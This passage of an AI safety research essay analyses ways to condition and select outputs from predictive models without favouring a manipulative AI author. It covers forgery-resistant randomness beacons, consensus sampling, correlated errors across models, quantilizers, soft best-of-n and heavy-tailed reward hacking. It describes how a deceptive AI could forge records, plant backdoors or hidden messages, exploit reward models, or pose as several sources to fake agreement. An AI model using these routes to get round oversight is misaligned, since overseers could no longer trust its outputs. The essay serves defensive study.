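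In one experiment, a small neural network predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. Publishing a prediction changed the profit, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if the network published a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones, because it had learned to predict the profit each company would make if nobody read the prediction.

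Armstrong and O'Rourke's AI earns nothing when people read its answer, so it ignores that case whether or not it believes that the random event has happened. A predictive model has to account for the evidence in its prompt that the event happened, and one possible explanation is that the record was forged.

### How hard the record must be to forge

Let d be the probability of the required roll, and let g be the probability that the AI forges a record of it when the die lands on something else. If natural worlds never contain forgeries, the update factor is

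[d + (1 − d)g] / d

| Chance that the AI forges the record | Factor, billion-sided die | Factor, thousand-sided die |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in a billion | 2 | 1.000001 |
| 1 in a million | 1,001 | 1.001 |
| 1 in a thousand | 1,000,000 | 2 |
| 1 | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 |

To keep the factor small, forgery has to be less likely than the roll. A record that fails one time in a million is good enough for a thousand-sided die but not for a billion-sided one. An AI in the predicted world also learns from the promise exactly which number to forge.

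Hubinger and colleagues worry about this too, because the predicted AI might hack the generator or trick people into believing that the number was random. They conclude that in practice the condition would still make a deceptive AI more likely.

The Colorado University Randomness Beacon, a public service that publishes random numbers, shows how well people can protect such a record. *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues, 2024) describes how the beacon measures pairs of entangled photons at two stations about 110 metres apart. The measurements happen too close together in time for a signal to pass between the stations, even at the speed of light. This lets the researchers certify that nobody could have known the results in advance. Each successful run produces 512 random bits. If the user's condition is that the first 30 bits of a particular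 run are all zero, the probability of meeting it is about one in 1.07 billion.

The beacon also protects the record of each step. Every new block of data contains a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the previous block, so anyone who alters a block has to rewrite all the later ones. The organisations involved also store one another's hashes, so a forger would have to rewrite all their records unnoticed. Part of the input comes from an outside service and becomes known only after the other parties have committed to their data, so an AI that controlled only the photon experiment couldn't aim for thirty zeros. According to NIST, the US standards agency that runs the experiment, participants can spot manipulation immediately.

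But Kavuri and colleagues assume that the recording devices are secure and work correctly. An AI that had secretly taken over both the experiment and the outside service could enter false data at the start, and the hashes would then protect the false data. The cryptography might also fail. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December that researchers testing unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't say that hashes were affected, and newer post-quantum standards are not affected. Still, we can't assume that today's cryptography will hold against a superhuman forger.

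The user also has to put the record in the prompt. The thirty zeros almost certainly never appeared in the real world, so the user has no genuine record to copy, and good security prevents forging one. The user could write a news report saying that experts checked the record, but an AI could fake that report without tampering with the beacon. Hubinger and colleagues suggest leaving out details that are impossible to fake and letting the model fill them in, though they note that the gap might reveal that the text is a prompt.

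A perfect record still wouldn't rule out a simulation, because its operator can choose any number. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a lucky random number might make the model suspect that its data come from a simulation. People in the predicted world could suspect the same about their world and change their behaviour. Suppose they start with odds of 1 to 1,000,000 that they live in a simulation whose operator would force the required number. After seeing a billion-sided die land on that number, they should put the odds at 1,000 to 1 in favour. With a thousand-sided die, the odds would be only 1 to 1,000, but the user would get 10 bits of selection instead of 30.

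## Mixing selected outputs with unselected ones, and mixing models

A user can also select only some of the time. With probability λ they take an output that meets condition C, and otherwise they take one straight from the base distribution. The overall risk and benefit are then weighted averages of their values with and without selection.

In the earlier example of a rare manipulative source that always meets the condition, P(M) is 0.001, P(C) is about 0.002 and P(M | C) is about 0.5. With λ = 0.1, the overall chance of a manipulative output is

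0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 5.09%

This is about a tenth of the risk of always selecting, but the chance of an honest output that meets the condition also falls, from 50% to 5.09%. Among the outputs that meet the condition, the manipulative share is still 50%. Mixing makes each of these outputs λ/P(C) + 1 − λ, or 50.9, times as likely as in the base distribution, whichever source produced it, so the odds between the sources stay the same. A reader who uses only the outputs that meet the condition therefore faces the same 50% risk per output used as a reader who always selects.

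If each honest success has a fixed value and each manipulative output does a fixed amount of harm, the expected result changes linearly as λ goes from 0 to 1. Either λ = 0 or λ = 1 is therefore at least as good as any mixture.

Mixing makes sense when there is a limit on overall risk. A laboratory that accepts at most a 1% chance of manipulation per output could set λ to 0.018, which means selecting about one time in 55. If the unselected outputs aren't useful, the laboratory could get almost the same protection by skipping them and making fewer selected requests.

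A lower overall risk is also valuable when harm grows faster than the number of manipulative outputs. Suppose three outputs, each from its own source, feed into one decision, and manipulative sources succeed only if they wrote at least two of them. If the user always selects, this happens half the time. With λ = 0.1, it happens 0.75% of the time, about 67 times less often, while honest successes fall only about tenfold.

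### Requiring two models to agree

Combining models can change the odds between sources among the accepted outputs, which mixing with the base distribution can't do. Suppose a user puts the same request to two models and accepts an answer only if both give it. Each model's selected answer is manipulative with probability r. For simplicity, assume that two honest answers always match, two manipulative answers always match, and an honest answer never matches a manipulative one.

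If the two sources are independent, the manipulative share of accepted answers is

r² / [r² + (1 − r)²]

Agreement between two models squares the odds of manipulation. If r is 10%, the odds are 1:9 for a single model and 1:81 for the pair.

The sources may not be independent, for example because both developers trained on the same bad data. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If we replace errors with manipulation and give both models the same rate r, it becomes

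P(both manipulative) = r² + ρr(1 − r)

where ρ is the correlation between the two. The table uses r = 10%.

| Correlation ρ | Both manipulative | Both honest | No agreement | Manipulative share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 81.0% | 18.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 83.7% | 12.6% | 4.2% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 86.4% | 7.2% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 90.0% | 0% | 10.0% |

Correlation between two models raises the chance that both are manipulative by a larger factor when manipulation is rare. If r, the chance that a given model is manipulative, is one in a thousand, two independent models are both manipulative one time in a million. With a correlation of 0.3, both are manipulative about 300 times as often.

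When r is above one half, squaring the odds increases the manipulative share. If r is 60%, agreement between independent models raises the share to 69%, while at 50%, as in the example of mixing, it stays the same. A second model can therefore make a modest condition safer, but not one so demanding that most of the outputs meeting it are manipulative.

Honest models also have to agree with each other fairly often. If two honest answers match only one time in ten and r is 10%, the manipulative share of accepted answers is 11%, slightly worse than with one model. Two long research reports almost never match word for word, so the user needs another definition of agreement.

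### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, compare the probabilities that different models give to the same text. The user has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The user also chooses a maximum number of rounds, R. The method works as follows:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output from it.
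2. Calculate the probability of that output under every model.
3. Accept it with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these figures divided by the average of all k.
4. If the output fails, start again. After R failures, abstain, which means giving no answer.

For example, suppose a user has three models and assumes that two are safe. An ordinary answer has probabilities of 1%, 2% and 3% under the three models. The two smallest average 1.5% and all three average 2%, so the method accepts the answer 75% of the time. Another answer, which contains a hidden message, has a probability of one in ten under the model that planted the message and one in a billion under the other two, so the method accepts it about three times in a hundred million.

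Kalai and colleagues prove that, with up to R rounds of sampling, the chance of returning an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. In each round, the chance of returning a given output is the average of the s smallest probabilities the models assign to it. That can't exceed its average probability under the s safest models, whatever the other models do, and over R rounds the total chance is at most R times as large. With three models, s = 2 and R = 10, if two models each produce something unsafe one time in a million, the risk is at most one in 100,000, even if everything the third model writes is unsafe. Picking one of the three at random would give a risk of about one in three.

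The user doesn't have to recognise or even define an unsafe output. This is an advantage over a filter, because some hidden messages and planted security flaws provably can't be detected from the output alone.

The drawback is that the method may abstain. If each round accepts an output with probability Z, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is (1 − Z)ᴿ. Z depends on how much the safe models overlap. For two models, the overlap is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of the two probabilities, so it is one for identical models and zero for models that never write the same thing. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by at least 0.2, the chance of abstaining is at most 0.9ᴿ, which is 35% after ten rounds and 12% after twenty.

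The guarantee covers the risk per request, which can be far lower than the risk per answer. Suppose the safe models again have a risk of one in a million, but they overlap so little that Z is one in ten thousand. With ten rounds, the method answers about one request in a thousand. The risk per request is still at most one in 100,000, but up to 1% of the answers could be unsafe. A user who repeats the request until an answer appears therefore faces a risk of up to 1%.

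The follow-up paper *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* removes abstention. It assumes that fewer than half of the models are unsafe and reports a safety rate five times as high as consensus sampling's. But Kalai and colleagues proved that no method that always answers can guarantee a risk below 1/Z times that of the safe models for every possible set of unsafe outputs, so the best possible guarantee is weak when the safe models rarely overlap.

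### What "safe" has to mean

Consensus sampling can work with models that aren't independent, but it needs s of them to be safe, and correlation makes that less likely. If each of three models has a 10% chance of being unsafe, at least two are unsafe 2.8% of the time if they fail independently, and 10% of the time if they always fail together.

The models must also be safe on the particular prompt, with a risk well below 1/R. A demanding prompt can make all of them unsafe at once. If half of each model's probability goes to manipulative sources after the prompt, the bound reaches 100% with only two rounds and guarantees nothing. Kalai and colleagues make a similar distinction between backdoors and jailbreaks. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, in more than k − s models. But some jailbreaks, prompts that get around safety training, already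 work on many models. A prompt that only a manipulative source could satisfy would be more like a jailbreak, since every good predictor might respond to it in the same way.

In the image experiment, one of three sources hid a fictitious credit card number in each of its pictures. Consensus sampling returned none of these pictures for 30 prompts, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. This was an easy test because the two ordinary sources were the same model and so overlapped completely, while the third stood out by giving its own picture a probability of one.

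Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (*Defense via Consensus*, 2026) tested consensus sampling on language models they had fine-tuned on different datasets. In one test, two models had learned to end every reply with a joke, but each began its replies with a different word from the other's. Consensus sampling abstained on every request because neither model would have written the other's opening.

Narang and colleagues got better results by looking for agreement at every token. One of their rules gives each token the lowest probability that any model assigns to it, then rescales these probabilities to sum to one. A new model trained on text generated with this rule kept the joke in 94% of its replies and used neither opening word in 320 replies. But the effect of the rescaling can accumulate over a long text, so Kalai and colleagues' bound doesn't apply to this rule.

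Averaging the models' probabilities would have been much less effective, because it weakens a bad influence without removing it. If one of two models makes a token twice as likely and the other leaves it unchanged, the average (mixing with λ = 1/2) still makes it 1.5 times as likely.

The strict rule also removes a useful behaviour if even one model never learned it. Narang and colleagues therefore tried requiring support from only three of four models. With one model trained on bad medical advice, 1 of 80 answers was bad. That rose to 13 with two such models and 36 with three. Narang and colleagues didn't test sources that adapt to a known rule, and one manipulator posing as several sources could supply the agreement the rule requires.

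### How often models make the same mistakes

Several studies have measured how often independent models are wrong together, but nobody has measured how often they would be manipulative together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. On a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

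*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) also found that, across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when the comparison left out pairs from the same developer. Its similarity measure takes the agreement between two models, subtracts the agreement their accuracies would produce by chance, and divides by the largest excess possible.

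Choosing models from different families helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues asked 15 open models to judge the same claims and trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. Much of the overlap came from the models' individual error rates, which choosing different families doesn't reduce.

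Correlations between pairs of models also don't show how often a whole group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 competition mathematics problems, and all of them missed the same 17, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. No vote among these models could have scored above 94.8%, because a vote can only choose an answer that some model gave.

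Majority votes usually fall well short of that ceiling. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), Tieman and Markou chose groups of five models whose writing differed most in structure. Majority votes in these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, a small improvement on the 12.7 from equally capable groups.

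Requiring every model to agree helps more, at least on some subjects. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families agreed on 85% of the problems in one mathematics benchmark, and 99.5% of those answers were correct. But on GPQA's science questions, only 77% of the unanimous answers were correct.

Drawing more samples from one model has a different limit. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that repeated estimates from one model scatter almost independently around that model's own average error on each question. Taking more of them removes the scatter and leaves the average error. Those average errors in turn had a correlation of about 0.6 to 0.8 between models. A common formula, given in *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), turns N votes with correlation ρ into

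N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, eight votes count as 2.6, and no number of votes counts as more than 3.3.

These correlations describe ordinary mistakes, so we can't assume they equal ρ for manipulation. That ρ could be much lower if the danger is a bad disposition that only one developer's model has. It could be close to one if the condition itself makes a manipulative source the best explanation, because models trained on much the same text would probably make the same inference.

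### When one bad sample is already too many

Hubinger and colleagues considered splitting alignment research into parts and running many short predictions in parallel. If each run independently has probability p of predicting a manipulative AI, the first such prediction comes after about 1/p runs on average. With p = 1%, a hundred runs have about a 63% chance of including at least one.

The runs may instead share a cause. The model may be certain whether hostile AIs are likely, while the user is not. Then either all the runs are manipulative or none are, and reading a hundred is no riskier than reading one. Correlation therefore lowers the risk for a user who reads every output, but it also makes agreement between outputs weaker evidence.

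Hubinger and colleagues suggest comparing similar independent runs and taking a majority vote. If each of three runs has a 1% chance of coming from a manipulative source, such sources can win the vote only if they wrote at least two of the answers, which happens about 0.03% of the time. But the chance that at least one run is manipulative is about 3%.

Voting therefore helps only if predicting a malign AI within the group "isn't itself catastrophic", as Hubinger and colleagues put it. Their example of a catastrophic case is a predicted AI that tries to hack the computers it is running on. Consensus sampling has the same limitation, because its guarantee covers the outputs it returns but not the ones it draws and rejects. Three votes are more than thirty times as safe as one run if only the accepted answer can do harm, but about three times as dangerous if any manipulative output is fatal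 as soon as the model produces it.

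## Weaker and softer conditions

Voting and consensus sampling don't change how demanding each request is. A user can also ask for less, which directly lowers the update factor. Jermyn and Lucassen ended their exchange about random choice with the rule that one should use the least specific condition that achieves the goal.

### Leaving out details

*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* had already recommended the "broadest possible sufficient condition". Thinking through a specific mechanism helps a user estimate whether a plan would work, but if the condition includes that mechanism, natural worlds have to match it too.

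For example, suppose a user wants to read the work of a large new research institute, and the probability that one is founded in a natural world is 1 in 50. Specifying the donor might lower this to 1 in 500, and also specifying the month of the gift might lower it to 1 in 6,000. If a manipulative AI can foresee all of these details, the update factor rises from 50 to 6,000. With prior odds of 1 to 999, the added details raise the chance of manipulation from 5% to 86% without improving the institute's research.

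Details that the AI can't foresee cancel out, as before. A realistic news report needs some details, so the user should make them arbitrary.

A weaker condition must still be enough to secure the goal. "Humanity survives" is broader than "researchers solve alignment", but it also includes the worlds in Wentworth's example where a catastrophe stopped AI development.

Lucassen and Hubinger suggest using hindsight to find conditions that achieve more for the same risk. Suppose researchers chose agenda A over agenda B five years ago, fairly accidentally, and now know that B would have worked. They could take a model whose training data ends before that choice and condition it on them choosing B. If they had a one-in-three chance of choosing B, the update factor is at most 3. Asking the same model for a breakthrough of unspecified origin might give a factor in the hundreds. The model must be able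 to work out B's results itself, because the prompt supplies only the choice.

Hubinger and colleagues consider another modest request, asking a model for advice on how to condition it safely before asking it to solve alignment. Human researchers are more likely to make progress on safe conditioning than on alignment, so a predicted answer is more likely to come from humans. The answer might be that no safe method exists, in which case a laboratory that had risked its lead on finding one would have wasted that lead.

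### The capability elicitation frontier

A very demanding prompt can also ask for more than the model can write. Hubinger and colleagues point out that this adds risk for no benefit, because the prompt makes an AI author more probable while the output stays at the model's level. They call the boundary where requests match the model's best abilities the capability elicitation frontier. To find it, they suggest listing conditions from likely to unlikely, measuring output quality under each, and stopping when quality no longer improves.

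The table applies this to four invented conditions, again with prior odds of 1 to 999 and a manipulative source that always meets the condition.

| Chance that a natural source meets the condition | Benchmark score | Chance of manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 40 | 1.0% |
| 1 in 100 | 60 | 9.1% |
| 1 in 999 | 65 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 65 | 90.9% |

The fourth condition is clearly a mistake. The third may be one too, since it gains five points but raises the risk from 9% to 50%. No one should therefore ask for more than the point where scores stop rising, and the best request may be well below it.

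The measurement is itself risky, because the user has to draw outputs under the fourth condition to discover that it adds nothing, and some of those outputs may be manipulative. A rising score also doesn't show that the author is still human, because a model able to write better than any human could do so while predicting an AI author. Hubinger and colleagues accept this limit and hope that careful conditions can safely extend requests from the level of a typical human to that of the best conceivable group of humans, but not beyond it.

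### Quantilizers

A user can also keep the same scoring method but search less hard for a high score. In *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced a proposal of this kind by its researcher Jessica Taylor. Her quantilizer picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of the base distribution, keeping the outputs' relative probabilities, whereas a maximizer takes the output with the highest score. With q = 1 the quantilizer makes an ordinary draw from the base distribution, and as q shrinks it behaves more like a maximizer.

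If no outputs tie at the cutoff, the new probability of an output x is

Q(x) = P(x)/q if x is in the top fraction q, and 0 otherwise

This is the distribution that a filter with the same cutoff would give. Its safety guarantee takes one line to prove. Let c(x) be the harm an output does, which can be zero but not negative. No output becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so

Σ Q(x)c(x) ≤ Σ [P(x)/q]c(x) = (1/q) × Σ P(x)c(x)

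A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of an ordinary draw. If unselected outputs do an average of one unit of harm per million draws, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does an average of at most one unit per 100,000 draws. The user doesn't have to know what the harm is, because the proof works for every possible harm function c. The cap on how much selection can favour a hidden cause is the special case where c(x) is the probability that the cause produced x.

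A quantilizer also gets the highest average score of any rule that makes no output more than 1/q times as likely as it was before selection. The highest average comes from raising the probability of the best output to the limit, then the second best, and so on until the total probability reaches one. This happens after the top fraction q, which gives the quantilizer. Any other rule within the limit moves probability from better outputs to worse ones.

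A rule with a weaker limit also lacks this guarantee. It could make some output more than 1/q times as likely, and if all the harm comes from that output, the expected harm rises by a factor of more than 1/q.

*when to use quantilization* restates Taylor's results and asks how small q should be. If k is the average hidden harm of an ordinary draw, measured in the same units as the score, then the user can count on a value of at least

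(average score of the top fraction q) − k/q

Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the top fraction q has an average score of 1 − q/2. The guaranteed value is highest at q = √(2k). For k = 0.02, the best q is 0.2, which guarantees 0.8, compared with 0.48 for an ordinary draw. If k is 0.5 or more, the user does best by not selecting at all.

The case for quantilizing depends on what the score leaves out. If the hidden harm of any single output is known to stay within a tolerable limit, picking the highest-scoring output may be better. If outputs can have unlimited hidden benefits and harms, only imitating the base distribution still provides a guarantee. For example, a person's ordinary decisions might sometimes do great unseen harm and equally great unseen good, and a quantilizer could keep the harm while losing the good. The post leaves open whether important tasks avoid this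 problem.

### Weighting outputs by their scores

The best rule is different if the limit is on KL divergence. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, start from the usual aim of raising the average score while subtracting a penalty of 1/λ for each nat of divergence. The solution weights each output exponentially by its score s(x):

Q_λ(x) = P(x) × exp(λs(x)) / Z

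Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. For any distribution Q, with KL divergence in nats,

λ × (average score under Q) − KL(Q ‖ P) = ln Z − KL(Q ‖ Q_λ)

The last term is zero when Q equals Q_λ, and otherwise it lowers the total. Any distribution with a higher average score than Q_λ must therefore be further from P than Q_λ is.

The table compares several rules when the score is an output's percentile in the base distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1.

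| Rule | Average score | KL divergence | Largest increase in an output's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, top 10% | 0.950 | 3.32 bits | 10 times |
| Exponential weighting, λ = 27.2 | 0.963 | 3.32 bits | 27.2 times |
| Exponential weighting, λ = 10 | 0.900 | 1.88 bits | 10 times |
| Best-of-19 | 0.950 | 2.88 bits | 19 times |

For the same divergence, exponential weighting beats the quantilizer by 0.013, but it raises the probability of the very best outputs almost three times as much. The quantilizer is therefore the better choice for a user worried about a rare source that writes those outputs, though exponential weighting may suit one who mainly wants to preserve the model's general behaviour.

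### Whether this helps a generative model

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn observed that a conditioned generative model is a natural way to build a quantilizer. The user could prompt it with a description of a good person who wants to accomplish a task, sample many plans and keep one of the best. But Jermyn doubted that this would make the model much more useful for alignment.

One reason is that the guarantee weakens as selection gets stronger. A single draw might portray a capable biologist of today. Many draws might turn up the same biologist on the best day of their life, a better biologist than any now living, or a deceptive AI posing as one. The other reason is that selection takes a lot of computing power. With q = 0.001, about ten bits of selection take about a thousand draws, and Jermyn suspected that a larger model would use the computing power better.

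Someone replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that don't imitate anything, and that nobody proposed them to make generative models safer. They thought the safety lost through filtering was fairly unimportant compared with the danger of starting from an unsafe base distribution. To reduce the cost of filtering, developers might train a second model on the filtered outputs.

The arithmetic supports the reply's emphasis on the base distribution. If 1% of unselected outputs are manipulative and all of them score in the top 10%, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 returns a manipulative output 10% of the time. Doubling q halves that risk but admits worse outputs. Removing 90% of the manipulative outputs from the base distribution would cut the risk to about 1% without lowering the cutoff.

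The prompt makes it harder to say what the base distribution is. Ryan Carey remarked in *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021) that a prompted language model is already a quantilizer with a very small q, equal to the probability that a human would write the prompt. For the 300-bit prompt in the earlier example, the guarantee therefore puts no limit on harm. The real risk may be far smaller, but a user who wants a meaningful guarantee has to use the model's distribution after the prompt as the base and find some other reason to trust it.

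### Soft best-of-n

Drawing exactly from the exponentially weighted distribution is impractical for a language model, because Z is a sum over every possible text. Soft best-of-n approximates it by drawing n outputs and picking one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λs). If three outputs score 1, 2 and 3 and λ is 1, their chances are 9%, 24% and 67%. With λ = 0 all three are equally likely, and with a very large λ the method becomes ordinary best-of-n.

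A small λ limits the risk from a hidden cause however many outputs the user draws. If scores lie between 0 and 1, no output becomes more than

n × exp(λ) / [exp(λ) + n − 1]

times as likely. For n = 100 and λ = 2, this is 6.9, compared with 100 for ordinary best-of-100. It never exceeds exp(λ), or 7.4, for any n.

Khalaf and colleagues also introduced Best-of-Poisson, in which the user draws a random number of outputs and keeps the best. When scores are evenly spread, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the smallest possible for the same average score. The random number only sets how hard the user selects each time, so it doesn't hide the condition from a manipulative source.

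Their tests used scores with known faults. In one, a small model wrote 60,000 responses to a single prompt, and the researchers made true quality fall as the score rose among the highest-scoring responses. Even when this fault affected only the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ gave about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-n from around 50 draws onwards.

In the other test, the researchers trained small reward models on a large one's preferences, as Gao and colleagues had done, and deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. They scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Soft best-of-n could stay at the peak in cases where the results of ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell. When the small model's scores were misleading throughout, the best choice was λ = 0, which ignores them.

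To choose λ, the user needs a sample of outputs with both the score and the true quality. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a stronger but more expensive judge to measure true quality. That is reasonable for ordinary mistakes, but if a manipulative source can fool the stronger judge too, the calibration will lead the user to select hard for that source's outputs.

Their search for the best setting relies on a theorem that true quality switches between rising and falling at most once as selection gets stronger. As stated, the theorem is too general. Suppose outputs below the 90th percentile of the score are bad, those between the 90th and 99th are good, those between the 99th and 99.99th are bad because they exploit a flaw, and the top 0.01% are good. The chance of a good output is then 70% for best-of-20, 5.5% for best-of-500 and over 99.9% for best-of-100,000, so it rises, falls and rises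 again. The theorem holds for these methods when true quality switches between rising and falling at most once as the score increases.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) takes another approach to best-of-n, using pessimism about uncertain scores. The method works with a single reward model, without retraining it. The paper cites earlier evidence that combining several reward models reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it.

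### When scoring errors have heavy tails

Whether softer selection helps also depends on how large the scoring errors can be. A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve, and a light tail otherwise, as with the normal distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a limit on KL divergence gives no protection when scores have heavy tails.

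Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t², so an error above 1,000 happens one time in a million. A developer trains the model to produce such errors 1% of the time and otherwise leaves it alone. This raises the average score by at least about 10 (0.01 × 1,000), with a divergence of only 0.12 bits from the original model. Producing errors above a million one time in 100,000 also raises the average by at least about 10, with a divergence of only 0.0002 bits. By using larger and rarer errors, the developer can make the divergence as small as they like, but true quality doesn't improve.

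A cap on the probability ratio would prevent this change. With q = 0.1, an error that happens one time in a million before selection can happen at most one time in 100,000 after it. But Kwa and colleagues show that a high cutoff can fail in another way when an output's score is its true quality plus an independent error. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the quality, then as the cutoff rises, the average quality of accepted outputs returns to what it was without selection, because an extremely high score almost always comes from an enormous error. A quantilizer with a tiny q would then give up most of its safety guarantee and gain almost no quality.

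With light enough tails and no upper limit on quality, the average quality of accepted outputs keeps growing as the cutoff rises. For example, if quality and error are independent and follow the same normal distribution with mean zero, quality accounts on average for half of any score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) likewise proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the tail of the gap between the measure and the goal determines whether optimizing the measure can backfire.

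Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed, while one test on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for unusual inputs that one of the reward models would overrate. If the Llama model had produced the best input they found 1% of the time, it would have moved by more than 13 nats and its average score would have risen by less than 0.03. These errors were therefore too small and too improbable to exploit in the way the proof describes.

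This is reassuring about those two reward models, but light-tailed scores don't prove that the errors are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think that independence probably fails in practice and that later reward models could have heavier tails. Developers can rule out heavy tails by capping the score, but a manipulative source could still earn the maximum, so the limit on the probability ratio still matters.

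### One strong condition or several weak ones

A plan may need several unlikely things to happen. The user can put them all in one query, or ask about each separately and combine the answers. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* compares these options for a plan with two independent steps, whose natural probabilities are x₁ and x₂. As before, n is the prior probability of a natural source, and we assume that a manipulative source always meets the condition and that one manipulative output is fatal. We also assume that each query has its own independent source.

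| Method | Chance of success | x₁ = 0.9, x₂ = 0.1 | x₁ = x₂ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about both together | nx₁x₂ / (nx₁x₂ + 1 − n) | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Ask about each separately | nx₁/(nx₁ + 1 − n) × nx₂/(nx₂ + 1 − n) | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Carry out step 1, ask about step 2 | x₁ × nx₂/(nx₂ + 1 − n) | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| Carry out both | x₁x₂ | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The figures use n = 0.9. A single query is slightly better than separate queries with one easy step and one hard step, but separate queries succeed almost three times as often when both steps are hard.

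Asking separately exposes the user to the prior risk twice, but no single world has to contain both unlikely events. Comparing the first two formulas gives a simple rule. Separate queries are better if

x₁ + x₂ < 1 − (1 − n)/n

For n = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.89. The answers differ because the first plan's probabilities add up to 1 and the second plan's add up to 0.2.

Lucassen and Hubinger found it strange that asking about both steps together always beats asking about one and carrying out the other. Both methods keep the same natural successes, but a user who carries out one step can fail at it even when the query's source is natural. If the user has already completed one step, the comparison no longer applies, and they should ask only about the other. As in the earlier comparison, carrying out the whole plan is best if its chance of success is above 89%.

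The gain from splitting can be much larger with more steps. Suppose a plan has ten independent steps, each with a natural probability of one half, and the prior odds of manipulation are 1 to 999. If one query covers the whole plan, the chance that its source is natural is 49%. If each step has its own query, the chance that all ten sources are natural is 98%. The plan requires ten bits of luck either way, but putting all ten in one condition favors a manipulative source much more.

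Splitting a plan further eventually raises the total risk, because each query adds the prior risk again. If manipulative sources are rare and the plan divides into equally likely independent steps, the total risk is lowest when each step has a natural probability of about 37%, or 1.44 bits. A one-in-a-million plan would then need 14 queries. With prior odds of 1 to 999, the total risk would be 3.7%, compared with 99.9% for a single query.

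These figures assume that the two events are independent. If one would make the other likely, a single query does better than the table suggests. For two steps that each have a 10% chance but happen together 9% of the time, a single query succeeds 45% of the time, compared with 8% if the steps were independent. The figures also assume that the sources behind separate queries are independent. Those sources may be linked, which would make reading many outputs less risky. Lucassen and Hubinger point out that a manipulative AI could weaken this link by hiding all evidence of itself from the internet. The model's predictions would then be split over whether the AI exists, and separate queries would give different answers.

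Splitting is also less safe if the harm comes from combining the answers. Suppose a user takes each of ten program components from the top half of its own distribution. Each component becomes at most twice as likely, but a particular combination can become 1,024 times as likely. If ten harmless-looking components together form a backdoor, the quantilizer's guarantee only limits the increase in the backdoor's probability to a factor of 1,024.

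### How much to put in each query

The earlier limit also applies to independent queries, so the user should expect a manipulative output after about 1/p of them. In the ten-step example, p is 0.2% for each query, so the limit is about 500 queries. A research project that needed 10,000 such answers would receive about 20 manipulative ones on average.

With longer queries, fewer are needed, but a hostile AI has more time to appear in the predicted world. Lucassen and Hubinger therefore advise fitting as much work as possible into each query before that chance becomes significant. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that a hostile AI already exists, and a further 0.005% × L² chance that one appears during a query covering L years. The risk per year of research is then 0.105% for one-year queries, 0.045% for queries of four and a half years, and 0.105% again for twenty-year queries. The middle length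 is best in this example, provided the research divides into tasks that different groups could do in parallel.

Many tasks don't divide that way, because one result is the starting point for the next. But Hubinger and colleagues warn against simply putting one query's output into the next prompt, because research that appears overnight points to a hidden AI.

Suppose the next step has a natural probability of one half, but natural worlds contain the earlier result only one time in a thousand. If the prior odds of a manipulative source are 1 to 999, the chance that the second query has a natural source is 99.8% counting only the next step, but 33% counting the earlier result too. If a third prompt includes two such results, each independently that unlikely, the chance is about 0.05%. The user could describe the earlier work as having taken a year in the predicted world, but the condition then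 has to include that year's success, so the user is again making a single demanding query.

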